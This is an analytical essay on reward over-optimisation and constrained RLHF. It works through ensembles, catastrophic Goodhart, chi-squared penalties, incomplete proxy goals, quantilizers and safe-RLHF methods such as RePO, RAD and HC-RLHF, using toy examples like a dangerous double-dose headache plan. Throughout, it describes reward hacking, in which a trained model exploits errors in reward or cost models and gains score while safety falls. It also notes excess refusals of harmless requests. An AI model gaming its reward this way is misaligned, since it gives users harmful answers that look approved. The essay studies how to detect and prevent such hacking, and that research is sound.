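Another way to look for unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Suppose four models all give the careful answer B a score of 1, but give C scores of 3, 3, 2.5 and −1. The average for C is 1.9, so C still wins. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, −1, so B wins. Another method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. If the multiple is 0.5, C scores 0.5 and B wins again.

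This works only if at least one model scores C correctly. If all four learned from data with no answers like C, they could all score it near 3, and their agreement would make the wrong score look reliable. In the gold-model experiments by Dai and colleagues, most of the alternatives to their method, including ensembles, still over-optimised. In their test with GPT-4o as the judge, worst-case optimisation avoided a serious decline but ended with a smaller improvement.

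Wolf and colleagues found that with 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one. With 160-million-parameter models, both averaging and worst-case optimisation improved substantially and came close to the results of pooling all the data. Ensembles may therefore be more useful when each member is better, but training with several reward models also takes more compute.

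### When a KL penalty can fail

A developer who can't locate the peak can't always rely on a strong KL penalty to keep the model from passing it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that no KL penalty is strong enough if the errors in the score are heavy-tailed. This means that very large errors are rare, but as errors get larger, their frequency falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

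In the proof, a tiny fraction of the model's answers have huge errors in their scores. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ in the reference model. A trained model could raise that chance to 10/t and leave its behaviour otherwise almost unchanged. Each of those errors adds more than t to an answer's score, so together they add at least 10 to the average. At t = 1,000, this affects one answer in 100, and the KL divergence is 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, it affects one answer in 100,000, and the divergence is only 0.0003. The gain in score can therefore stay the same, or grow, while the KL penalty shrinks towards zero.

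This doesn't work with a lighter tail. If the chance of an error above t were exp(−t), the same method would require a KL divergence of about 10 at either value of t.

The name "catastrophic Goodhart" is a little misleading. In these cases the model gets a very high preference score, but its true quality ends up no better than the reference model's because nearly all its answers are the same as before. Whether the result is also dangerous depends on what the few answers that did change contain.

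Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise quality as far as one likes. The earlier argument that independent noise can't make quality fall had a similar condition, that the averages of certain exponentials be finite, which heavy tails violate.

Current reward models may not have this problem. The researchers examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from the larger model. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Two models are a small sample, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors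 are light-tailed too. The researchers also think errors and quality are probably not independent in practice. If scores are heavy-tailed, capping the reward removes the unlimited gains the proof depends on.

*Correlated Proxies* instead proposes replacing the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average of (p/ref − 1)² over the reference model's answers. Because it squares the ratio, it rises very steeply when a rare answer becomes common. In the heavy-tailed example, it is about 100,000 at t = 1,000 and 100 million at t = 1,000,000, so the penalty for the trick grows as the KL divergence falls.

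The χ² divergence also gives a guarantee about true quality. For a single answer to a prompt, the argument is short. Rescale the score u and the true quality v so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference model, and let ρ be their correlation there, which must be positive. Then u can be split into two parts,

u = ρ × v + √(1 − ρ²) × z

where z has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with v. Training can't raise the average of z by more than √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Whatever part of the gain in score z can't account for must come from v, so

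gain in v ≥ (gain in u − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

The argument applies to any second quality with a known correlation. In the headache example, the correlation between score and safety in the reference model is 0.88, which gives these minimum values for expected safety:

| η | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Guaranteed safety | Actual safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
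| 2 | 0.61 | 8.0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 189 | −1.81 | −1.64 |

The guarantee is close to the true value in every row, and it shows safety falling below the reference model's 0.49 by η = 2. From η = 1 to η = 3, the KL divergence grows about twentyfold and the χ² divergence more than six-hundredfold, nearly all of it because of C. A limit on the χ² divergence would therefore have stopped C from becoming common. It would equally discourage a rare answer that was much better than the rest, because the divergence does not measure how good an answer is.

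The guarantee also depends on ρ, and estimating ρ requires measuring the true quality of the reference model's answers, including the rare ones. As in the earlier forecast, a sample of 500 answers would probably include no C. Score equals safety for both A and B, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the χ² term would vanish. At η = 3, the formula would then give a lower bound of 1.84 on expected safety, but the actual value is −1.64.

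## The case that no fixed list of goals is complete

A floor protects a quality only if someone thought to set one for it. Stopping early depends on a measure of true quality, which can also be incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens to whatever the designer leaves out of the goal. Their model covers any machine that pursues an incomplete goal, though it fits some better than others.

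The model represents the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. True utility measures how good the world is for them, and it rises whenever one attribute rises and the rest stay the same. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so they can't all rise forever. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. A designer gives the machine a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to increase the proxy for as long as it can.

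Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little without affecting the proxy and use the freed resource to increase an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the state couldn't have been final.

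Suppose an assistant's answer has room for 10 sentences, of which a give advice and b give safety warnings. Each extra sentence of either kind helps less than the one before, so let true utility be √a + √b. The proxy counts only advice, and the answer starts with two sentences of advice and five of warnings:

| Advice | Warnings | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
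| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The first three new sentences of advice fill empty space without lowering utility. After that, each one displaces a warning. Losing the last warning lowers utility by 0.84, more than the 0.47 drop from losing the first four combined.

We can extend the example with a third attribute, sentences about how sure the assistant is, so that utility is √a + √b + √c. The answer starts with 2 sentences of advice, 5 warnings and 3 sentences about uncertainty, with a utility of 5.38. A developer worried about warnings requires at least four of them. Maximising advice then leads to 6, 4 and 0, with a utility of 4.45. The floor preserves four warnings, and the result is better than the 3.16 of an answer with only advice, but the answer loses every sentence about uncertainty.

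The floor can even make answers worse at a given level of advice. Without it, an answer with six sentences of advice might have kept an average of 2.5 warnings and 1.5 sentences about uncertainty, for a utility of 5.26. With the floor, nearly all the cuts that make room for the advice have to come from the unprotected attribute.

### How large the loss can be

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the loss has no limit when two conditions hold. First, for any level of utility, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either infeasible or worse than that level. Formally, the feasible states at or above each level of utility must form a compact set. Second, the lowest possible value of some unnamed attribute must be low enough.

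For example, let utility be a + b, and let the resource limit be 2^a + 2^b ≤ 20. With b at 0, a can reach 4.25. Letting b fall to −100 raises a only to 4.32, while utility drops from 4.25 to about −96. A machine that maximises only a will still lower b for that small gain.

This example adapts one from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, which criticises the conditions on two grounds. The conditions exclude any utility with a lowest possible value, though a proxy can fail there too, as in the example with the warnings. They also don't guarantee that anything gets worse in practice, because the unnamed attribute may reach its minimum before much harm is done. For example, if the assistant had started with two sentences of advice and two warnings, and ended with advice alone, utility would have risen from 2.83 to 3.16.

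Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. At least one unnamed attribute must start above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than the starting state. This holds for an answer that starts with two sentences of advice and five warnings, but not for one that starts with two of each. A developer could try to check this condition by asking whether an answer with no warnings, however good its advice, would be worse than what the assistant writes now. If so, and the theorem's other assumptions hold, maximising the proxy must end in a loss. None of these results indicates how soon that loss would occur.

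### Changing the goal along the way

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider having the machine keep every unnamed attribute constant. In the two-attribute example, the machine could then add advice only in the unused space, and the answer would stop at five sentences of each attribute, the best possible outcome. More generally, any increase in a suitably chosen proxy would also increase true utility. This remedy is difficult because the machine has to leave unchanged many things that nobody has listed for it.

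Their other remedy is for people to inspect the results at regular intervals and give the machine a new proxy or switch it off. That isn't enough by itself because, in the worst case, the machine could destroy a great deal of some unnamed attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone looked. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. The researchers therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning it gives up an unnamed attribute only to gain as much as possible of a named one.

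The proxy should then include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the largest gain in true utility per unit of resource. With advice at 2, warnings at 5 and uncertainty at 3, the sensitivities are 0.35, 0.22 and 0.29. For now, it is therefore right to add advice in place of either of the others. Adding advice lowers its sensitivity, so somebody has to change the proxy before that sensitivity drops below that of the sentences being replaced.

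Combining both remedies leads to the best possible outcome. At each step, the proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds the others constant. Starting from 2, 5 and 3, the machine first trades warnings for advice until there are 3.5 of each, which raises utility from 5.38 to 5.47. It then makes smaller and smaller trades until all three attributes equal 3.33, with a utility of 5.48, compared with 4.45 for the fixed proxy with a floor.

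These guarantees hold only if utility and costs are well behaved, with diminishing returns, and the machine changes the world slowly compared with the time between inspections and doesn't interfere with people who want to change its proxy. Neth makes a more basic objection that, to choose the right proxy at each step, people must be able to measure every attribute and know how much each one adds to true utility, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

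A weaker version, which Neth calls "chill optimization", requires only that people can tell whether things are getting better or worse overall. They stop when things get worse, build a better proxy and start again. Even telling this can be hard, since harm may appear late or have some other cause. A person who followed bad headache advice may not find out for weeks.

In preference training, the closest equivalent is to have raters make new choices between the latest model's answers. Raters who see that the warnings have disappeared can start to prefer answers that contain them. But this adds only the qualities that raters notice are missing, and the users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it.

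### Harmless omissions and complete lists

The theorem describes what happens if a list of goals is incomplete, but it doesn't prove that every list must be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that lists are incomplete because engineering and human attention have limits. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a reason why this would be true of AI systems that use tools. Any two tools can interact in a way that needs its own check, and 10 tools make 45 pairs, while 20 make 190. If the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of qualities they cover shrinks towards zero.

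A single test of the final result might catch many of those faults at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score gives the system only one dimension of feedback and so leaves nearly everything uncontrolled, but I don't think that conclusion follows.

Maximising true utility would neglect nothing, even though it is a single number. A single score fails when it is the wrong function of the qualities, and judging the final result does not make the right function easier to find.

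Some omissions are harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change that raises the proxy can lower the true total. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true total from 2 to 1.

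Even the harmless omission becomes harmful if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy, which counts the other two rooms, and 1 on the true total. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true total. This is a small case of the earlier result about stochastic policies, which include language models because they also choose their answers at random.

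Staying close to the reference model doesn't restore the guarantee. The proof works for any set of policies that has some volume, including the set of all policies within a small KL divergence of the reference model. But a hackable proxy doesn't necessarily lead to hacking, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict.

Even a complete list of attributes wouldn't be enough if the proxy got the trade-offs wrong. Suppose an answer has 10 sentences and the proxy is 2a + b, where a is the number of sentences giving advice and b is the number giving warnings. An answer with five of each scores 15, while an answer with only advice scores 20, so maximising the proxy removes the warnings even though they count towards the score.

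Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general version for attributes that can't grow without limit. For any point on the Pareto front, however little people value it, some proxy that rises with every attribute is maximised there. In their example, a restaurant agent trained to care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still sacrifice satisfaction completely. The damage therefore depends on how bad the worst point on the front is. A floor does help in this case, because somebody has named the attribute that needs protecting.

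The same paper considers proxies that are right almost everywhere. Two trains approach a junction where two switches allow four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. If a proxy agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1, optimising it enough will cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a proxy that misjudges only one state can lead to the worst outcome. In a continuous world, a proxy can agree with people almost everywhere and still give a very high value to a tiny region around the worst possible point.

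These theorems show that disastrous proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one, and Cross and colleagues call their own spike unnatural. Still, if the high score for the plan with the double dose is an error, that plan is a small spike of this kind. The reward model could then score 99.9% of the reference model's answers correctly and still lead training to the dangerous plan.

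### Which assumptions hold for a language model

The assumption of a shared resource holds only in part. Sentences compete for space if raters prefer short answers, and a model that gives one answer more often must give others less often. But the theorem also requires that lowering an unnamed quality always makes it possible to raise a named one. In the headache example, answer D had the same useful plan as C, with a normal dose and a warning. Removing the warning wouldn't make D more useful, so training for usefulness wouldn't favour removing it. The theorem therefore describes real conflicts between qualities better than it describes simple omissions. Anthropic trained models that were both very helpful and much less harmful, which suggests that qualities often compete less than the theorem assumes.

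The assumption of unlimited optimisation fails most clearly. With only answers A, B and C, safety approaches its lowest possible value of −5 as the strength of optimisation, η, grows without limit, but at η = 1 it is higher than in the reference model. The railway example shows how much the starting point matters. One of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues consider has the same exponential form as KL-penalised training. If all four settings are equally likely at first, the trains crash 70% of the time at η = 10. If the reference model causes a crash only once in a million times and chooses equally among the other settings, they crash about seven times in a million at η = 10. With that reference model, crashes wouldn't reach 50% until η was about 127.

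A limit on KL divergence also protects qualities that nobody has named. Pinsker's inequality shows that the average of any quality with a fixed range can't change by more than that range times √(KL/2). With a divergence of 0.02, that average can't fall by more than a tenth of the range. Kwa and colleagues prove a related limit for quantities without a fixed range, as long as extreme values are rare enough.

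Useful training usually goes much further than that. At a divergence of 2, the inequality allows a quality to fall by its entire range, so it rules out nothing. Choosing the best of 10 answers already gives a divergence of 1.40, and some of the reinforcement-learning runs described earlier passed 200.

A cap on KL divergence also creates a shared resource. Kwa and colleagues imagine a model that can adjust the true quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors in the score, and how severely it does so. All three use up the permitted divergence. They suspect that once the score is high, training gains more by giving up quality than by exploiting errors less often. True quality would then return to roughly the reference model's level. This would waste the training run, but the result would be much better than the theorem's minimum.

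Wang and Huang reach a similarly moderate conclusion with a system that responds partly to its score and partly to the true goal. Suppose the score values advice correctly but ignores warnings. If the score and the true goal have equal weight, the system's best allocation of 10 sentences is eight of advice and two of warnings, with a utility of 4.24. If the score has 90% of the weight, warnings get an average of only 0.1 sentences, and utility is 3.46. Warnings get too little space in both cases, but they don't disappear. The paper contains no experiments, and it is hard to measure how much weight a real model gives to the true goal.

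Correlation between named and unnamed qualities can also help, depending on its source. Suppose good advice requires at least one sentence of warnings for every two of advice. Maximising advice then gives 6.67 sentences of advice and 3.33 of warnings, with a utility of 4.41. But if the two only tend to occur together in ordinary answers, training can separate them, as it did in the headache example despite a correlation of 0.88 between score and safety. Neth notes that such correlations disappear because, by the theorem, optimisation drives the unnamed attributes down.

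When a language model is trained with a KL penalty, the objective has no term for an unnamed quality, so that quality's level depends on how closely it is tied to the score and how far training moves the model. It need not end at its minimum, but it can still fall, which is reason enough to want some protection that doesn't depend on a list of goals.

Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which choose at random from the highest-scoring fraction of actions instead of always taking the best. With a fraction of one tenth, no answer can become more than ten times as common as it was in the reference model, so the same limit applies to every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of. In the three-answer example, the top tenth of the reference model's answers is 1% C and 99% B. The expected score is 1.02 and expected safety is 0.94, whereas ordinary training at η = 2 gave 1.07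 and 0.36. The limit would give much less protection if the reference model already gave dangerous answers 5% of the time, because those answers could then make up half of the output.

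## What a satisfied constraint guarantees

A model trained under a safety constraint may still be dangerous. The constraint usually limits the average harmfulness of the model's answers, so some answers can still be harmful. The cost model, which scores harmfulness, may also be wrong, and training may stop before it reaches the solution the theory describes.

### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

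Suppose a model answers two prompts, and the cost model gives one answer −10 and the other +5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a cap of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use this example to explain what they call "safety compensation".

The scale of the costs makes the problem worse. Safe RLHF's formula for turning costs into probabilities gives an answer with a cost of −5 a 0.7% chance of being harmful, and one with a cost of −10 a 0.005% chance. That difference hardly matters to a user, but it lowers the total cost by 5, enough to offset an answer with a cost of +5, which has a 99.3% chance of being harmful. A model can therefore offset dangerous answers by wording its refusals even more cautiously. A cap on the average probability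 of harm would remove most of this effect, since two answers with costs of −10 and +5 have an average probability of about 50%.

In the headache example, suppose each answer's cost is its safety score with the sign reversed. A then has a cost of 0, B has −1, and C, the plan with the double dose, has 5, so five B answers offset one C answer in the average. At η = 3, capping the average cost at zero reduces C's share only from 43.5% to 16.1%.

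Peng and colleagues looked for the same effect in real training by running Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B with three sets of prompts. They chose one set so that the model's average cost was already below the cap, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF made the model no safer on those prompts. Near the end of training, about a third of the 128 answers in a batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under their own method. Because they picked the prompts to expose the problem, the result shows that the gap can be large but not that it usually is.

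### A penalty on every unsafe answer

Rectified policy optimisation (RePO) replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. The two answers then have costs of 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the safe answer no longer offsets the other. This average can reach zero only if no answer has a positive cost, so capping it at zero also caps each answer's cost at zero.

Peng and colleagues use a penalty weight that rises whenever a batch contains unsafe answers and never falls. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier doesn't suit this requirement because the usual theory assumes that some model can score below the cap. Here the cap is zero, and an average of numbers that are never negative can't go below it. Training considers only helpfulness for safe answers, but weighs it against harm for unsafe ones. The penalty weight has an upper limit, which is 15 for Alpaca-7B. At that limit, helpfulness gets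 a sixteenth of the total weight on an unsafe answer, so the model could still learn to give one that is helpful enough.

The researchers trained Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, a smaller open model, and compared them with versions trained by Safe RLHF:

| Model | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Answers with a cost of 0 or less | Answers GPT-4o judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
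| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was almost 7 points below the cap, yet nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe. RePO reduced that share to under a tenth. The GPT-4o figures are lower throughout, but they come from about 500 prompts, most of them taken from other sets of hostile or risky requests, so they don't show that the cost model was too lenient.

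The stricter method also gave more helpful answers. One likely reason is that Safe RLHF keeps rewarding lower cost scores in answers that are already safe, whereas RePO stops at zero, so training can make those answers more useful instead. The comparison doesn't isolate this change, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. For Llama, they trained RePO with a learning rate two and a half times as high as Safe RLHF's, and for Alpaca they used a Safe RLHF model that other researchers had released.

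The RePO paper also didn't measure how often the method refuses harmless requests, which is where a per-answer limit is most likely to reduce helpfulness. SafeDPO, which also aims to exclude every unsafe answer, refused more harmless prompts than Safe RLHF did. Excluding every unsafe answer can also lower the expected score. In the headache example at η = 3, excluding C completely lowers it from 1.29 under the average cap to 0.95. All of that loss comes from giving up the dangerous plan, so a developer who considers C unacceptable would probably be happy to accept it.

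### Fixed penalties and whole distributions

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* keeps the cap on the average cost but enforces it differently. Training maximises

average reward − λ × max(average cost − cap, 0)

with a fixed λ, so the penalty applies only while the average is over the cap. In the ideal case, λ just has to be at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier that the constraint would need. A floor of 0.5 on safety at η = 3 needed a weight of 0.12 in the headache example, and any fixed penalty above 0.12 would lead to the same model. A developer who doesn't know the right weight can therefore choose one that is clearly too large.

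The paper also proves a bound that doesn't depend on knowing the multiplier. A model that meets the cap has no penalty, so the best model's penalty can't exceed the reward it gains by going over the cap. If rewards lie between 0 and 10 and λ is 1,000, the average cost can exceed the cap by at most 0.01. The published theorem gives the same figure for rewards between −10 and 10, but this argument supports only 0.02 for that range. In their experiments, the researchers chose a moderate λ by trial.

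They acknowledge that, despite the word "certifiable", their objective enforces safety on average and not for each answer. However, their cost model scores answers from 0 to 1, which limits how far safe answers can offset unsafe ones. If the average cost is capped at 0.1, at most a fifth of answers can have a cost of 0.5 or more, however safe the rest are.

Human judges compared the new method's answers with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks. For harmlessness, they preferred the new method's answer in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455. For helpfulness, they preferred the new method's in 602 and Safe RLHF's in 503. The new method therefore lost no helpfulness relative to Safe RLHF, but the researchers had changed both the cost model and the penalty, and either change could explain the improvement.

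In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, risk-sensitive alignment via dominance (RAD), aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means the trained model should exceed any given cost level no more often than the reference model does. In the headache example, C could then make up no more than 0.1% of answers, and the expected score at η = 3 would be 0.95, about the same as with C excluded. But this standard is relative to the reference model, so if that model gave C 5% of the time, the trained model could too.

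The constraint that RAD uses in training is weaker than dominance. It sorts each model's answers by cost and compares the two lists rank by rank. It then adds up the gaps at ranks where the trained model's answer has the lower cost, counts ranks where it does worse as zero, and requires the total to reach a set minimum. In the headache example, ordinary training at η = 2 raises B's share from 49.9% to 80.3%, for a total improvement of 0.30. This model would satisfy a minimum of 0.3, even though C's share has risen from 0.1% to 8.8%. The researchers note that their measure doesn't by itself certify dominance. Requiring the gaps at ranks where the trained model does worse to total zero would certify it.

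RAD can also give extra weight to the answers with the highest cost. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the model trained at η = 2 shows no improvement and fails. The average cost of that tenth rose from 0.05 to 4.4, while the overall average only moved from −0.49 to −0.36. The weighting lets a developer decide how much rare harms count, which a cap on the ordinary average doesn't allow.

In the researchers' experiments, RAD's answers were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, including on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside the training data. They describe RAD's helpfulness as competitive with Safe RLHF's, so it may have been slightly lower.

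### When the cost model is wrong

None of these constraints helps if the cost model scores a dangerous answer as safe. Suppose it gives C a safety score of +1 instead of −5. At η = 3, measured safety is 0.97, but true safety is −1.64. A floor of 0.85 never binds, so the Lagrange multiplier stays at zero and training proceeds as if there were no constraint. A per-answer limit would also allow C, because the cost model gives it the same score as B.

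Raising the floor on measured safety to 0.99 slightly lowers true safety, to −1.67. To reach that floor, training has to replace most of the remaining A answers, and it replaces them with B and C in their existing proportions.

Testing the cost model on the reference model's answers would probably not reveal the error, because the cost model scores only one in a thousand of them wrongly, and its average error across all of them is 0.006. But training makes C 435 times as common, which raises the average error to 2.61.

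Real cost models make far more mistakes than this one. Peng and colleagues fitted one to help estimate costs during the Llama runs. On test data, it correctly classified 86% of answers as safe or unsafe and ordered 67% of pairs correctly.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes two sources of such errors. A safe answer can get a high cost only because raters compared it with an even safer one. Five answers to a prompt allow ten comparisons but have only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Cost models may also score answers by their wording instead of their meaning. In one example, Safe RLHF's cost model classified advice to call a locksmith as unsafe. These mistakes make a constraint needlessly strict, but a cost model that relies on keywords can also pass a harmful answer that doesn't contain them.

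The researchers fitted their own cost model to safe and unsafe labels alone, then trained a language model against it. When they ran the cost model on 1,000 of the language model's answers, it classified 898 as safe. Human experts judged 56 of those 898 (6.2%) unsafe.

These mistakes don't show that training had exploited the cost model. Exploitation should have made the new cost model less reliable on answers from the language model trained against it than on answers from other models, but it was more reliable on them. It passed 786 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, and experts judged 72 of those 786 (9.2%) unsafe. This is weak evidence against exploitation, since the new language model may write fewer unsafe answers of every kind. A more informative test would have experts check the passed answers of one language model before and after training. If the unsafe share rose while the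 model was supposedly becoming safer, exploitation would be the obvious explanation.

In the same experiment, Safe RLHF's own cost model reportedly passed only 94 of the 1,000 answers (9.4%) from the Safe RLHF model. That result needs checking, because in Peng and colleagues' tests a Safe RLHF cost model passed 90.6% of the answers from a Safe RLHF model. Different prompts could explain some of the difference, but so could a reversed sign or a misplaced threshold.

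### What a high-confidence test certifies

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test after training. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest. It then has the trained model answer the prompts it set aside, and releases the model only if

average cost + t × standard deviation / √m ≤ cap

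Here m is the number of prompts in the test, and t depends on δ, the risk the developer accepts of releasing a model whose true average cost exceeds the cap. With 4,000 prompts, a δ of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 8, the margin for sampling error is 0.16. If the cap is zero, a model with a measured average cost of −0.2 would pass and one with −0.1 would fail. If a model fails, the algorithm returns no model, and the developer can keep the old one.

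Training uses a much larger margin so that the model is likely to pass the test. With the researchers' settings and a batch of 128 answers, the margin would be about half a standard deviation, or 4 points in this example. GPT-4 compared answers from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF models, both based on Llama3.2-3B, on 100 test prompts. It preferred HC-RLHF for harmlessness in 46 cases and Safe RLHF in 29. For helpfulness, it preferred HC-RLHF in 55 cases and Safe RLHF in 30, so the extra caution did not visibly reduce helpfulness. However, Safe RLHF might have done as well with a lower cap, so these results are not evidence that the test itself helped.

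The researchers also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times with δ at 0.1, and its average cost never exceeded the cap. That fits the guarantee, but all 30 models passed the test, so the trials don't show how well the test catches a model that exceeds the cap.

The guarantee applies to the cost model's average score. Suppose the cost model scores half of a model's answers at −10 and half at +5. With 4,000 prompts, the margin would be 0.15. The average plus the margin would be −2.35, so the model would pass easily even though half its answers were unsafe. The larger margin during training would have discouraged such a spread, but the test doesn't rule it out. If the cost model wrongly scores C as safe, a larger test only makes the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

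The cap also has no fixed meaning in HC-RLHF, because HC-RLHF fits its cost model only to comparisons. Adding 3 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, yet it could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF avoided this problem by using safe and unsafe labels to give its costs a meaningful zero.

A developer could avoid much of this by having people judge the answers in the final test. If they find no unsafe answers in a random sample of 300, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the model's answers to prompts like those in the test are unsafe. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers. This test would measure how often people judge an answer unsafe rather than an average cost, but raters who don't know that the double dose is dangerous would still pass C.

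Retesting weakens the guarantee. If a developer trains ten models that are all slightly over the cap, and each has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. Testing each model on fresh prompts with a δ of 0.01 would keep that chance below 10%.

Users' prompts can also change after release. Suppose 1% of the test prompts are hostile, with an average cost of +10, and the rest average −2. The average across all prompts is −1.88. If 20% of users' prompts are later hostile, the average rises to +0.4, even though the model hasn't changed. The researchers state that their guarantee assumes the mix of prompts stays the same, and they expect users to rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

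### Whether training reaches the solution

Even with a perfect cost model, training may not produce the model that a proof describes, because the language model and the Lagrange multiplier λ can oscillate around the solution instead of converging to it.

For example, let x be the model's distance from the solution and y the multiplier's. At each step, x falls by 0.1y and y rises by 0.1x. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the pair circles the solution once in about 63 steps but ends 1.37 away from it. The average position over those steps is only 0.06 away, so the average can look good even though training is drifting further out. The KL penalty helps prevent this. If it also reduces x by 5% at each step, the distance after 63 steps is only 0.28.

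Some proofs cover only such an average. The algorithm in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* trains a series of models, adjusts λ after each one and returns a model chosen at random from the series. Its theorem limits how far the average cost across the series can exceed the cap. If the models alternated between average costs of +3 and −3, the series would meet a cap of zero, but half the models would violate it, possibly including the last. To get the guaranteed average in use, a developer would have to keep every model and choose one at random for each prompt.

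The bound is also too large to usefully limit the violation for a real language model. It depends on how well the preference data cover the models' answers, and it grows with the number of possible prompts and answers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ different 100-token answers. The theorem does show that the violation shrinks to zero with enough data and enough rounds.

The experiments also differed from the algorithm the researchers analysed. In that algorithm, people label new answers as safe or unsafe in every round, so λ responds to human judgements. Because collecting those labels is expensive, one experimental version kept λ fixed, and another adjusted it with a public cost model. Errors in that cost model can therefore affect the second version.

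Finding λ need not involve oscillation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* keeps the language model frozen and sets λ before using it to choose answers. If the model could take any form, choosing λ would be a convex problem in one variable, which binary search can solve. The method estimates the average cost at each λ by reweighting a sample of the reference model's answers.

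That estimate can miss rare answers. In the headache example, a sample of 500 answers would probably contain no C, and the search would then set λ to zero for a safety floor of 0.5 at η = 3. The researchers also limit their claim about meeting the cap to methods that choose between complete answers. When the score guides generation token by token, they call the same λ a heuristic.

Fine-tuning is harder to analyse because a network's answers all depend on the same parameters and the problem is no longer convex. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat constrained training as a game between the parameters and the multiplier. They prove that one of their algorithms approaches a stationary point on average over a long enough run. At a stationary point, small changes to the parameters no longer improve the objective. At least one saved version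 of the model must therefore come close to such a point, but it may not be the last version, and a stationary point may not be the best solution.

The proof requires the objective to curve downwards as the multiplier changes, but an ordinary Lagrangian is a straight line in λ. A small penalty on large multipliers, (μ/2)λ², would supply the curvature, but the constrained score would then fall slightly below its floor. The multiplier would settle at the shortfall divided by μ. If a safety floor needs a multiplier of about 0.12 and μ is 0.1, safety ends up about 0.012 below the floor. That is a small loss in exchange for a proof, and a developer could offset it by setting the floor a little higher.

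A second algorithm handles objectives that don't curve in the required way, where ordinary updates may cycle. It keeps each update close to the previous position and calculates one step ahead before making the update. Like the first algorithm, it returns a randomly chosen version of the model, and its proof assumes there is a solution that the updates never point away from. The only language-model experiment tested the first algorithm on Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, and tracked the combined objective during training. It shows that training can settle in a small case, but it is weak evidence about whether a much larger model would meet its cap.

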